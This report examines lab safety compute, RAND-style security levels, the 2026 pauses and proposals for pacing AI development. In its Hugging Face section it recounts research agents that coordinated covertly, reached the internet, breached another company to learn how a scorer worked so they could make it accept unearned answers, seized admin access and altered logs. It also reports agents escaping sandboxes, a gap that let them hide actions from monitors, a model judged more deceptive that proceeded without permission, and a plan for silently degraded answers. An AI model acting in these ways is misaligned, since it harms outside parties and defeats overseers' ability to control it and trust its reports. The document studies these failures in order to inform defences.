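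The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike has since co-authored Anthropic's weak-to-strong study.

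In August 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported another 20% figure, OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring uses. This is a substantial amount, but it goes to watching models, not to research into making them safer. If the overhead applied to all of a lab's compute, monitoring would take up a sixth of the new total. A lab that counted this as safety compute could report a large share while running no safety experiments.

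Labs also fund outside researchers. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This brought the fund's total to more than £27 million. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and some may also get access to compute.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in the company, has much more to spend. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That sum covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as AI resilience, which includes model safety. Outside grants can pay for independent checking, which labs badly need, but they don't give a lab's own safety team any compute.

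Anthropic's share-sale prospectus lists at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, but doesn't give a separate figure for safety research. Even 1% of that would be about $59 million, enough for about 3,300 projects that each cost as much as the weak-to-strong study. No safety team could check that many. A team would probably do better to run fewer projects, test the best results on much larger models, and pay more people to try to disprove them.

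A lab could make a more useful promise than OpenAI's by committing a share of each year's research compute to safety research, so that the amount grew with the lab. It would define safety research narrowly enough to exclude routine monitoring and customer support. It would also publish how much compute the safety teams actually used, how long they waited for it, and whether anyone took chips from them before a product launch.

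## Securing models, research methods and research systems

The agents that speed up a lab's research also give thieves more reason to target it, and can cause breaches themselves. A lab therefore needs better security as its research accelerates, but security is slow to build.

### What acceleration changes

RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, pointed out that a thief who copies a model's weights needs little else to use the model, only enough chips to run it and its architecture, which the weights might reveal. Until recently, the thief would have gained only a product, but a model that can do AI R&D could also do the work of a research staff. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use such a model to build more powerful systems without having to assemble a talented human workforce.

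The number of AI researchers a thief could run with a stolen model depends on how many chips the thief has. In Davidson's toy calculation, the chips used to train a model could afterwards run 40,000 AI researchers. A thief with a tenth as many chips could run 4,000, or fewer if some of the chips were needed for experiments.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a lab train better models with the same compute, become more valuable when research speeds up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the past gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold a year. For a rival a year behind, stealing the lab's methods would therefore be like tripling its compute. If the lab's algorithms improved at three times that pace, the same theft would be like multiplying the rival's compute by 27.

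Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors, in a share-sale video that Willison (2026) transcribed, that the company's discoveries of this kind multiply each other's effects. A thief who stole several might gain less than this implies, because innovations can overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Each secret also goes out of date sooner. Suppose a thief copies all of a lab's methods once and then works at the ordinary pace, while the lab works three times as fast. After a year, the thief is two years of ordinary progress behind. A spy who stays inside the lab can keep passing on new methods, so faster research makes lasting access much more valuable than a single theft.

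A lab's strongest model may do valuable research long before customers can use it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the lab. If a lab waits until release to apply its strongest security, the model is less protected while it does this research.

Research agents need access to code, chips and internal documents, which gives a misaligned or hijacked agent many of the opportunities that a dishonest employee has. Well-behaved agents can leak secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted methods to staff who aren't allowed to see them.

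### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what the lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
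| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Very few people with access to weights, software that makes copying hard |
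| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A network with no connection to the outside |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Even then, RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

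The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Planners can therefore rely on the measures for the lower levels as standard good practice but should treat those for the upper levels as informed guesses.

AI can weaken a lab's protection even if the lab changes nothing, because it lets attackers do more with the same people, time and money, which are the resources RAND uses to measure them. A gang of ten with thousands of capable agents might manage the technical work of a hundred people, although the agents wouldn't give it a state's legal cover or access to communications networks.

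#### Why secrets are harder to protect than weights

A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so a lab can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the system that holds them. For example, copying one terabyte would take nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second.

Automated research makes a limit on outgoing data harder to keep, because the agents' output also has to leave the system. Anthropic has had about 30,000 agents working at once. If each wrote 50 tokens (fragments of words) per second at four bytes each, they would produce six megabytes per second. A limit that let all of this through would also let a terabyte out in about two days. The lab would have to compress the agents' output, restrict it or inspect it very closely. RAND's experts already disagreed in 2024 about whether such limits severely harm legitimate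 work.

Research secrets are hard to protect because a valuable idea can be very short. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The experts worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences, employees who take bribes and spies who get themselves hired.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, giving each person access only to the methods they need. They define five security levels for secrets to match RAND's five for model weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Compartmentalisation limits what a single spy can take, but also what each researcher can learn from colleagues.

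### Why the work must start before the danger is proven

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that some of the required measures could take years. Thiergart and colleagues, of a nonprofit task force, published their draft in March 2026 and began with these slow measures. Labs need to construct secure buildings, vet staff and check hardware suppliers. They also need chips that protect a model even after an attacker has taken over the computer around them. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and a lab can't influence a chip's design once it is finished.

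The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and says this requires starting now. It proposes that labs do the slow work first and keep the option of switching to SL5 within six months. A lab could then put off the most disruptive restrictions until it needed them.

Suppose the slow work takes 24 months and the switch takes six, while capabilities advance at three times the ordinary pace. Suppose also that the lab needs up to three months to notice a danger and decide. By the trigger formula, a lab that has prepared nothing must start when the dangerous level is 99 months of ordinary progress away (3 × (3 + 30)). A lab that has done the slow work can wait until the level is 27 months away (3 × (3 + 6)).

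Nobody can prove eight years of ordinary progress in advance that a model will be dangerous, so a lab that waits for proof before preparing will start too late. Predicting 27 months ahead is still hard, but much more realistic.

The task force may already be on too slow a schedule. It designed SL5 mainly for a lab close to fully automating its AI R&D, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI succeeds and SL5 takes until 2029, the automated researcher will run under weaker protection for at least nine months.

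The case against starting work on Security Level 5 (SL5) now is that the danger may never arrive. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, replies that creating the option of SL5 security doesn't by itself slow AI progress. However, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. A lab that doubts the danger could start with cheaper steps, such as asking chipmakers for security features and designing its next buildings so that it can shield them later.

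RAND generally advises labs to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. A lab that needs to reach several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

### What is known about labs' current levels

Planners have little public information for comparing labs' security. A talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security*, describes labs' security levels as "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this should become rarer. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a lab where this happens has not reached SL2, whatever its other protections.

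Some labs have published plans for security that they may not have achieved yet. In 2025, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had named no concrete security measures for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

The 2026 documents suggest that labs have many of the basic security measures but lack the top level, though they don't show where any particular lab stands in between. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already have the measures for the two lowest insight levels, but they didn't inspect any labs. The task force, which worked with security staff from frontier labs, still treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

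Labs could publish more without helping attackers. For example, a lab could state which security level an outside team tested it against, when the test took place and which systems the test covered.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

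OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But during earlier training runs, some had discovered that they could use a shared internal service to leave notes for each other and reach the internet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
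| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and starts fixing flaws |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board and regain internet access |
| July 11–13 | Agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack |
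| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Between July 13 and 19, the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says that customer data and products were unaffected.

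#### What the investigations concluded

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack. By then, the agents knew how to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

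Hundreds of agents broke into another company, which was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the answers.

OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have taught the model to look for similar tricks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

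OpenAI could have caught the attack with tools it already had. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The company had good reasons to test a model without all of its usual restrictions, but it could still have monitored the model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May had seen much of the problem, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. Better detection would not have been enough unless the warning also reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.

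The outside investigation covered only July 7 to 13, so it can't establish what happened during the earlier training runs. Forlini also points out that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the instructions contributed.

Labs that test agents one at a time could underestimate what agents can do together. On the message board, any agent could use a flaw that another had found, and agents could continue each other's work. A realistic containment test should therefore include many agents and let them communicate, inside a network the lab has cut off from everything else.

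Anthropic has also disclosed breaches during its own tests, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Weak isolation is especially risky in tests of hacking ability, because the lab is asking the model to attack something.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights. Its plan also includes regular automated security tests and a central process for responding to incidents, which should make one team's warning less likely to be overlooked.

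OpenAI is also spending much more compute on monitoring its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting. This would have been useful in July, when agents wrote openly about whether their actions were allowed. The improved monitor found the same behaviour in old records, but OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident, so this result is weak evidence of how well it will catch something new. The monitor could also miss plans that a model doesn't write down.

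Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a large commitment of scarce staff, but the total doesn't show how many are protecting models from theft or preventing agents from escaping.

Stronger outer defences solve only part of the problem. Without a route to the internet, the agents would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face, but they could still have attacked OpenAI's own cluster. The draft SL5 standard includes no measures specifically for misaligned AI, although its defences against state attackers should help. A lab also needs barriers between its internal systems, so that an agent that takes over one can't easily reach the others.

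### What security costs researchers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest insight levels to disrupt work very little. At the third level, researchers start to notice the restrictions, which include a ban on using their own devices for AI research. At the fourth, the lab bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems and strictly limits international travel. At the fifth, the lab bans remote work on protected methods, and some staff may have to live on site.

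These restrictions would be particularly hard on AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. One team might spend weeks on a problem that a team in another compartment has already solved.

Safety research could suffer even more. Interpretability researchers need direct access to model weights, so under the draft SL5 standard they would have to work inside the enclaves that hold the weights. The lab would have to test and approve all their code before they could run it there.

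If approval took four hours per experiment, ten one-hour experiments in a row would take 50 hours instead of ten, while ten week-long experiments would take only about 2% longer. The delay would therefore largely remove one of safety research's few advantages over capabilities research, which is that its experiments are short. The lab could reduce the delay by approving reusable tools in advance and by keeping small, harmless models outside the enclaves for early tests.

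Secrecy also makes it harder to check a lab's claims. People who judge whether a model is safe may need to know how several teams trained it, which conflicts with strict compartments. Outside assessors can face the same problem, as METR did at Anthropic. A lab could give a small, vetted safety group access across compartments, but spies would then have a strong reason to target it.

### How much slowdown is worth accepting

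The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security is expensive, and those who stressed the expense didn't generally deny that such security was needed. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular lab.

Whether better security helps a lab keep its lead depends on how much it slows research and how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and better security would slow its research by 10%. Over two years, the lab would lose 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security would have to reduce the chance of theft by 40 percentage points to make up for the slowdown, because 40% of six months is 2.4 months. With a 20% slowdown, it would have to reduce the chance by 80 points.

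A lab that cares only about its lead could therefore reasonably reject some of the more disruptive measures, but it would be ignoring most of the harm. Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the damage that a compromise of their systems could do, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that adopts strong security on its own may fall behind. It would keep its lead if its rivals accepted the same slowdown.

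Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI more widely might strengthen defences against misuse and make power less concentrated. They still recommend caution once models can rapidly improve themselves to the point of causing catastrophes. Securing its methods lets a lab choose whether to publish them, instead of leaving a thief to decide who gets them.

RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about access to weights. Some wanted to limit it to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this neither necessary nor feasible. To reduce the conflict, RAND suggests that researchers could work with a model through software that lets them run experiments but makes the weights hard to copy. A lab should try this before taking away researchers' access altogether.

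### Whether AI can repay some of the cost

AI can find security flaws as well as exploit them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found several previously unknown flaws. A lab could use the same ability on its own systems, in a controlled setting, and fix the flaws before anyone else exploits them.

AI may also reduce the engineering work needed to move to more secure systems. Brown said in Anthropic's investor video that Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, with almost no human help. Such work used to take dozens of engineers months. If AI can also speed up moving research tools into a secure environment, researchers could lose less time during the switch.

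Attackers benefit from AI too. Nevo expects them to adopt new tools faster, because defenders often have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate before using it. One advantage a frontier lab has is that it can use its strongest model on its own defences before outsiders have access to anything as good. That advantage shrinks if the lab's engineers can't fix flaws as fast as its agents find them, and the lab then also has to keep the list of unfixed flaws secret.

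Attackers also have routes that better software doesn't close. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding through software, the same chance through staff and the same through a supplier, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one route works is about 49%, and closing the software route completely would reduce it only to 36%. AI can save security engineers a great deal of time, but it can't stop an employee from taking a bribe or construct a secure building overnight.

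### Limiting public models' help with AI development

If a lab sells access to a model, a rival can get research help from it without stealing it. Anthropic tried to limit this help when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be less effective at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

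Anthropic argued that recent models could accelerate their own development and that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Technical limits would also stop those most willing to break the terms from gaining an advantage. But users wouldn't know when the limits were making Fable 5's help less effective, whereas Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible.

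Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. The secrecy could also have harmed safety work. Outside researchers who build training systems for their experiments wouldn't have known whether a poor suggestion was deliberate. Evaluators measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI R&D might have underestimated it, making an important warning sign less reliable.

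Jeremy Howard, whom Willison also quotes, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying that help to others. He proposed instead that the leading lab should not use its top model to advance the frontier, and that everyone else should have access to it. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but another lab could use the model to overtake the leader. He was right, though, that Anthropic's policy would have increased its own advantage.

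Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protests from researchers. Visible limits would have avoided the worst of the secrecy problem, but rivals would have learned which requests to rephrase, and Howard's complaint about unequal access would still have applied. Neither visible nor hidden limits would have worked against someone who had stolen the weights, because a thief can run the model without its maker's restrictions.

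## Deciding when to slow down or pause

If a lab can't finish its safeguards before its models become dangerous, it can still slow down its capabilities research to give safety work more time. How long it can usefully do this alone depends mostly on its lead over rivals, because a rival that keeps going will eventually build the dangerous model anyway.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose AI help has made a lab's capabilities research three times as fast and its safety research twice as fast. A year's worth of ordinary capability progress now takes four months. If the lab slowed capabilities research to its ordinary pace, the same progress would take 12 months, giving its safety teams eight extra months. At double speed, they could do what would ordinarily be 16 months of work in that time. This assumes that they keep their AI help, because if the lab slowed down by taking its newest agents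 away from everyone, safety research would slow down too.

The calculation also ignores rivals. Suppose the nearest one is three months behind and also works at three times the ordinary pace.

| What the lab does | Delay it gains | Extra safety work | Where it stands afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely for 3 months | 3 months | 6 months' worth | Level with the rival |
| Works at the ordinary pace for 4.5 months | 3 months | 6 months' worth | Level with the rival |
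| Works at the ordinary pace for 12 months | 8 months | 16 months' worth | 5 months behind |

A lab with a three-month lead can delay by three months before its rival catches up, whether it stops completely or slows down over a longer period. To gain all eight months, the lab would have to let its rival get there first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Three months may be a realistic lead. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

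A lab's lead lasts for less time when everyone's research speeds up. A rival that is three months behind at the ordinary pace of progress can reach the leader's current position in one month at triple that pace. A lab that is counting on its lead should therefore estimate how long the lead will last at the pace of research it expects when it will need the time.

If the lab's agents speed up its research before its rivals have anything similar, its lead grows. In principle, the lab could advance quickly, stop just short of the dangerous level of capability, and use its lead to study models much like the dangerous ones. But it would have to stop at the right moment despite heavy commercial pressure to continue, and a theft could erase the lead before the lab had used any of it.

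A three-month pause is long enough to check a backlog of results or repair a test environment. It is too short to complete a 24-month security project, so a lab can't rely on a pause to make up for starting long projects late.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, after agents had broken out of test environments.

| Start | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
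|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
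| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause was partial from the start. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each job and restarted those that met stricter isolation rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI used these to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before it restarted its largest run. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of that restart.

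OpenAI has since made very short pauses part of its routine. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on October 1 without internet access.

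OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes might still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

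OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base. The cancellation protected customers and cost OpenAI some sales, but it didn't necessarily slow capabilities research, which depends on what a lab trains and uses internally.

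Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On November 30 it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. That is a condition of sorts, but Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met.

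### Safety cases before training

A lab is less likely to restart too early after a pause if it has to argue in writing that restarting is safe. Other industries call this kind of written argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI models as well as deploying them.

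On September 28, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how OpenAI's process would work. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new flaw could invalidate the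 case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissenting report and the individual vetoes are probably the most useful parts. The report helps because a team that wants to finish its run has little reason to look for the best argument against continuing. The vetoes help because a committee that decides by majority can outvote the one member who is worried. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a veto only helps if somebody is willing to use it when a rival is about to release a better model.

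OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also says that these requirements slow the company's releases. The best evidence that the process works would be a published safety case that failed, with an account of what OpenAI changed as a result.

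### Where the chips go during a pause

OpenAI restricted work on Astra to higher-security environments on August 7, and published unusually detailed data on how its use of compute changed. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

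These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. If the total before the restrictions was 100, then:

| Models | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

A restriction that removed more than half of the Astra-class compute reduced total compute by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, and its staff reported the same. The data cover only one week and some of the company's workloads, so they can't show what happened to its research as a whole.

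How much this slowed capabilities research depends on how well work on other models can replace work on Astra. Compared with leaving all of the freed chips idle, the slowdown was about 57% as large if the reassigned chips were half as useful as before, and 15% as large if they were just as useful. Work on other models can replace work on Astra to the extent that small experiments show what works at the frontier. If they do, pausing the largest model mainly delays the use of new methods, and capabilities may jump when the lab resumes training it.

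Some of the lost work was probably safety work. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment jobs into the new environments first, which should have limited that loss, but it hasn't published how much of the reassigned compute went to safety.

A lab should therefore decide where the chips will go before it announces a pause, because research teams will quickly find other uses for them. Suppose safety research had been using 5 of the 100 units. Giving it the 15 units that Astra lost would have quadrupled its compute. If the safety teams had lacked the experts to check four times as many results, some of the chips could have served customers instead. That would have brought in revenue without immediately advancing research, although the lab could later have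 spent the money on more chips.

In its own account, OpenAI similarly says that debates about the pace of AI should cover how to use compute that new controls affect. A rule that limits only the training of the largest models would leave most of a lab's research compute free for other capabilities work.

### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

#### From pledges to conditions

AI companies' first safety policies had stricter written terms than later ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for many of them, but the company had loosened parts of it by 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic dropped a promise to define its next safety level, including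 warning signs, before releasing a model at the current level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite that relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

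In the worked example, a lab with no lead can't delay the danger by stopping alone, because its rival will still reach the dangerous level on the same date. But if two labs are tied, each can conclude that it has no lead, and neither will stop. The exemption for labs without a lead therefore applies in a close race, when safety teams have the least time. Each lab also has to estimate its own lead, and a lab that doesn't want to stop can choose a low estimate.

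OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow down automated AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300.

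The letter asks for technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, and people could support building them without wanting a slowdown now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan read the letter as resting on three claims: that full automation of AI R&D is close, that it would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about the first two but still want the government to prepare, starting with steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

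#### Amodei's plan

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, proposes slowing AI progress without halting it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the plan. Labs would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

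Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right", but he didn't commit to any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei called for laws that would block labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, won't use it for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab.

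Anthropic's strongest models have recently come out two or three months apart. If its capabilities researchers had to wait 14 days before using each new model, they would spend roughly a fifth of that interval on the previous one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep them a whole model behind. The longer wait would reduce how much each new model helps them build the next, and safety teams would get the benefit of the new model first.

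Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out, or say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

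#### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he proposed this because he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring and safety.

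The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't suggest a first limit or a date.

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits and said the first limit should require reliable monitoring. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards.

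Labs already measure perplexity, and it can show progress in pretraining before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that Pachocki acknowledges two serious weaknesses. Labs' figures are hard to compare, and perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Companies could therefore stay under the limit while later training made their models much more capable, so his proposal would have to rely heavily on its other evaluations to detect those gains.

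#### The opposition

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that companies sometimes delay models without an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so when a delay would lose them the lead.

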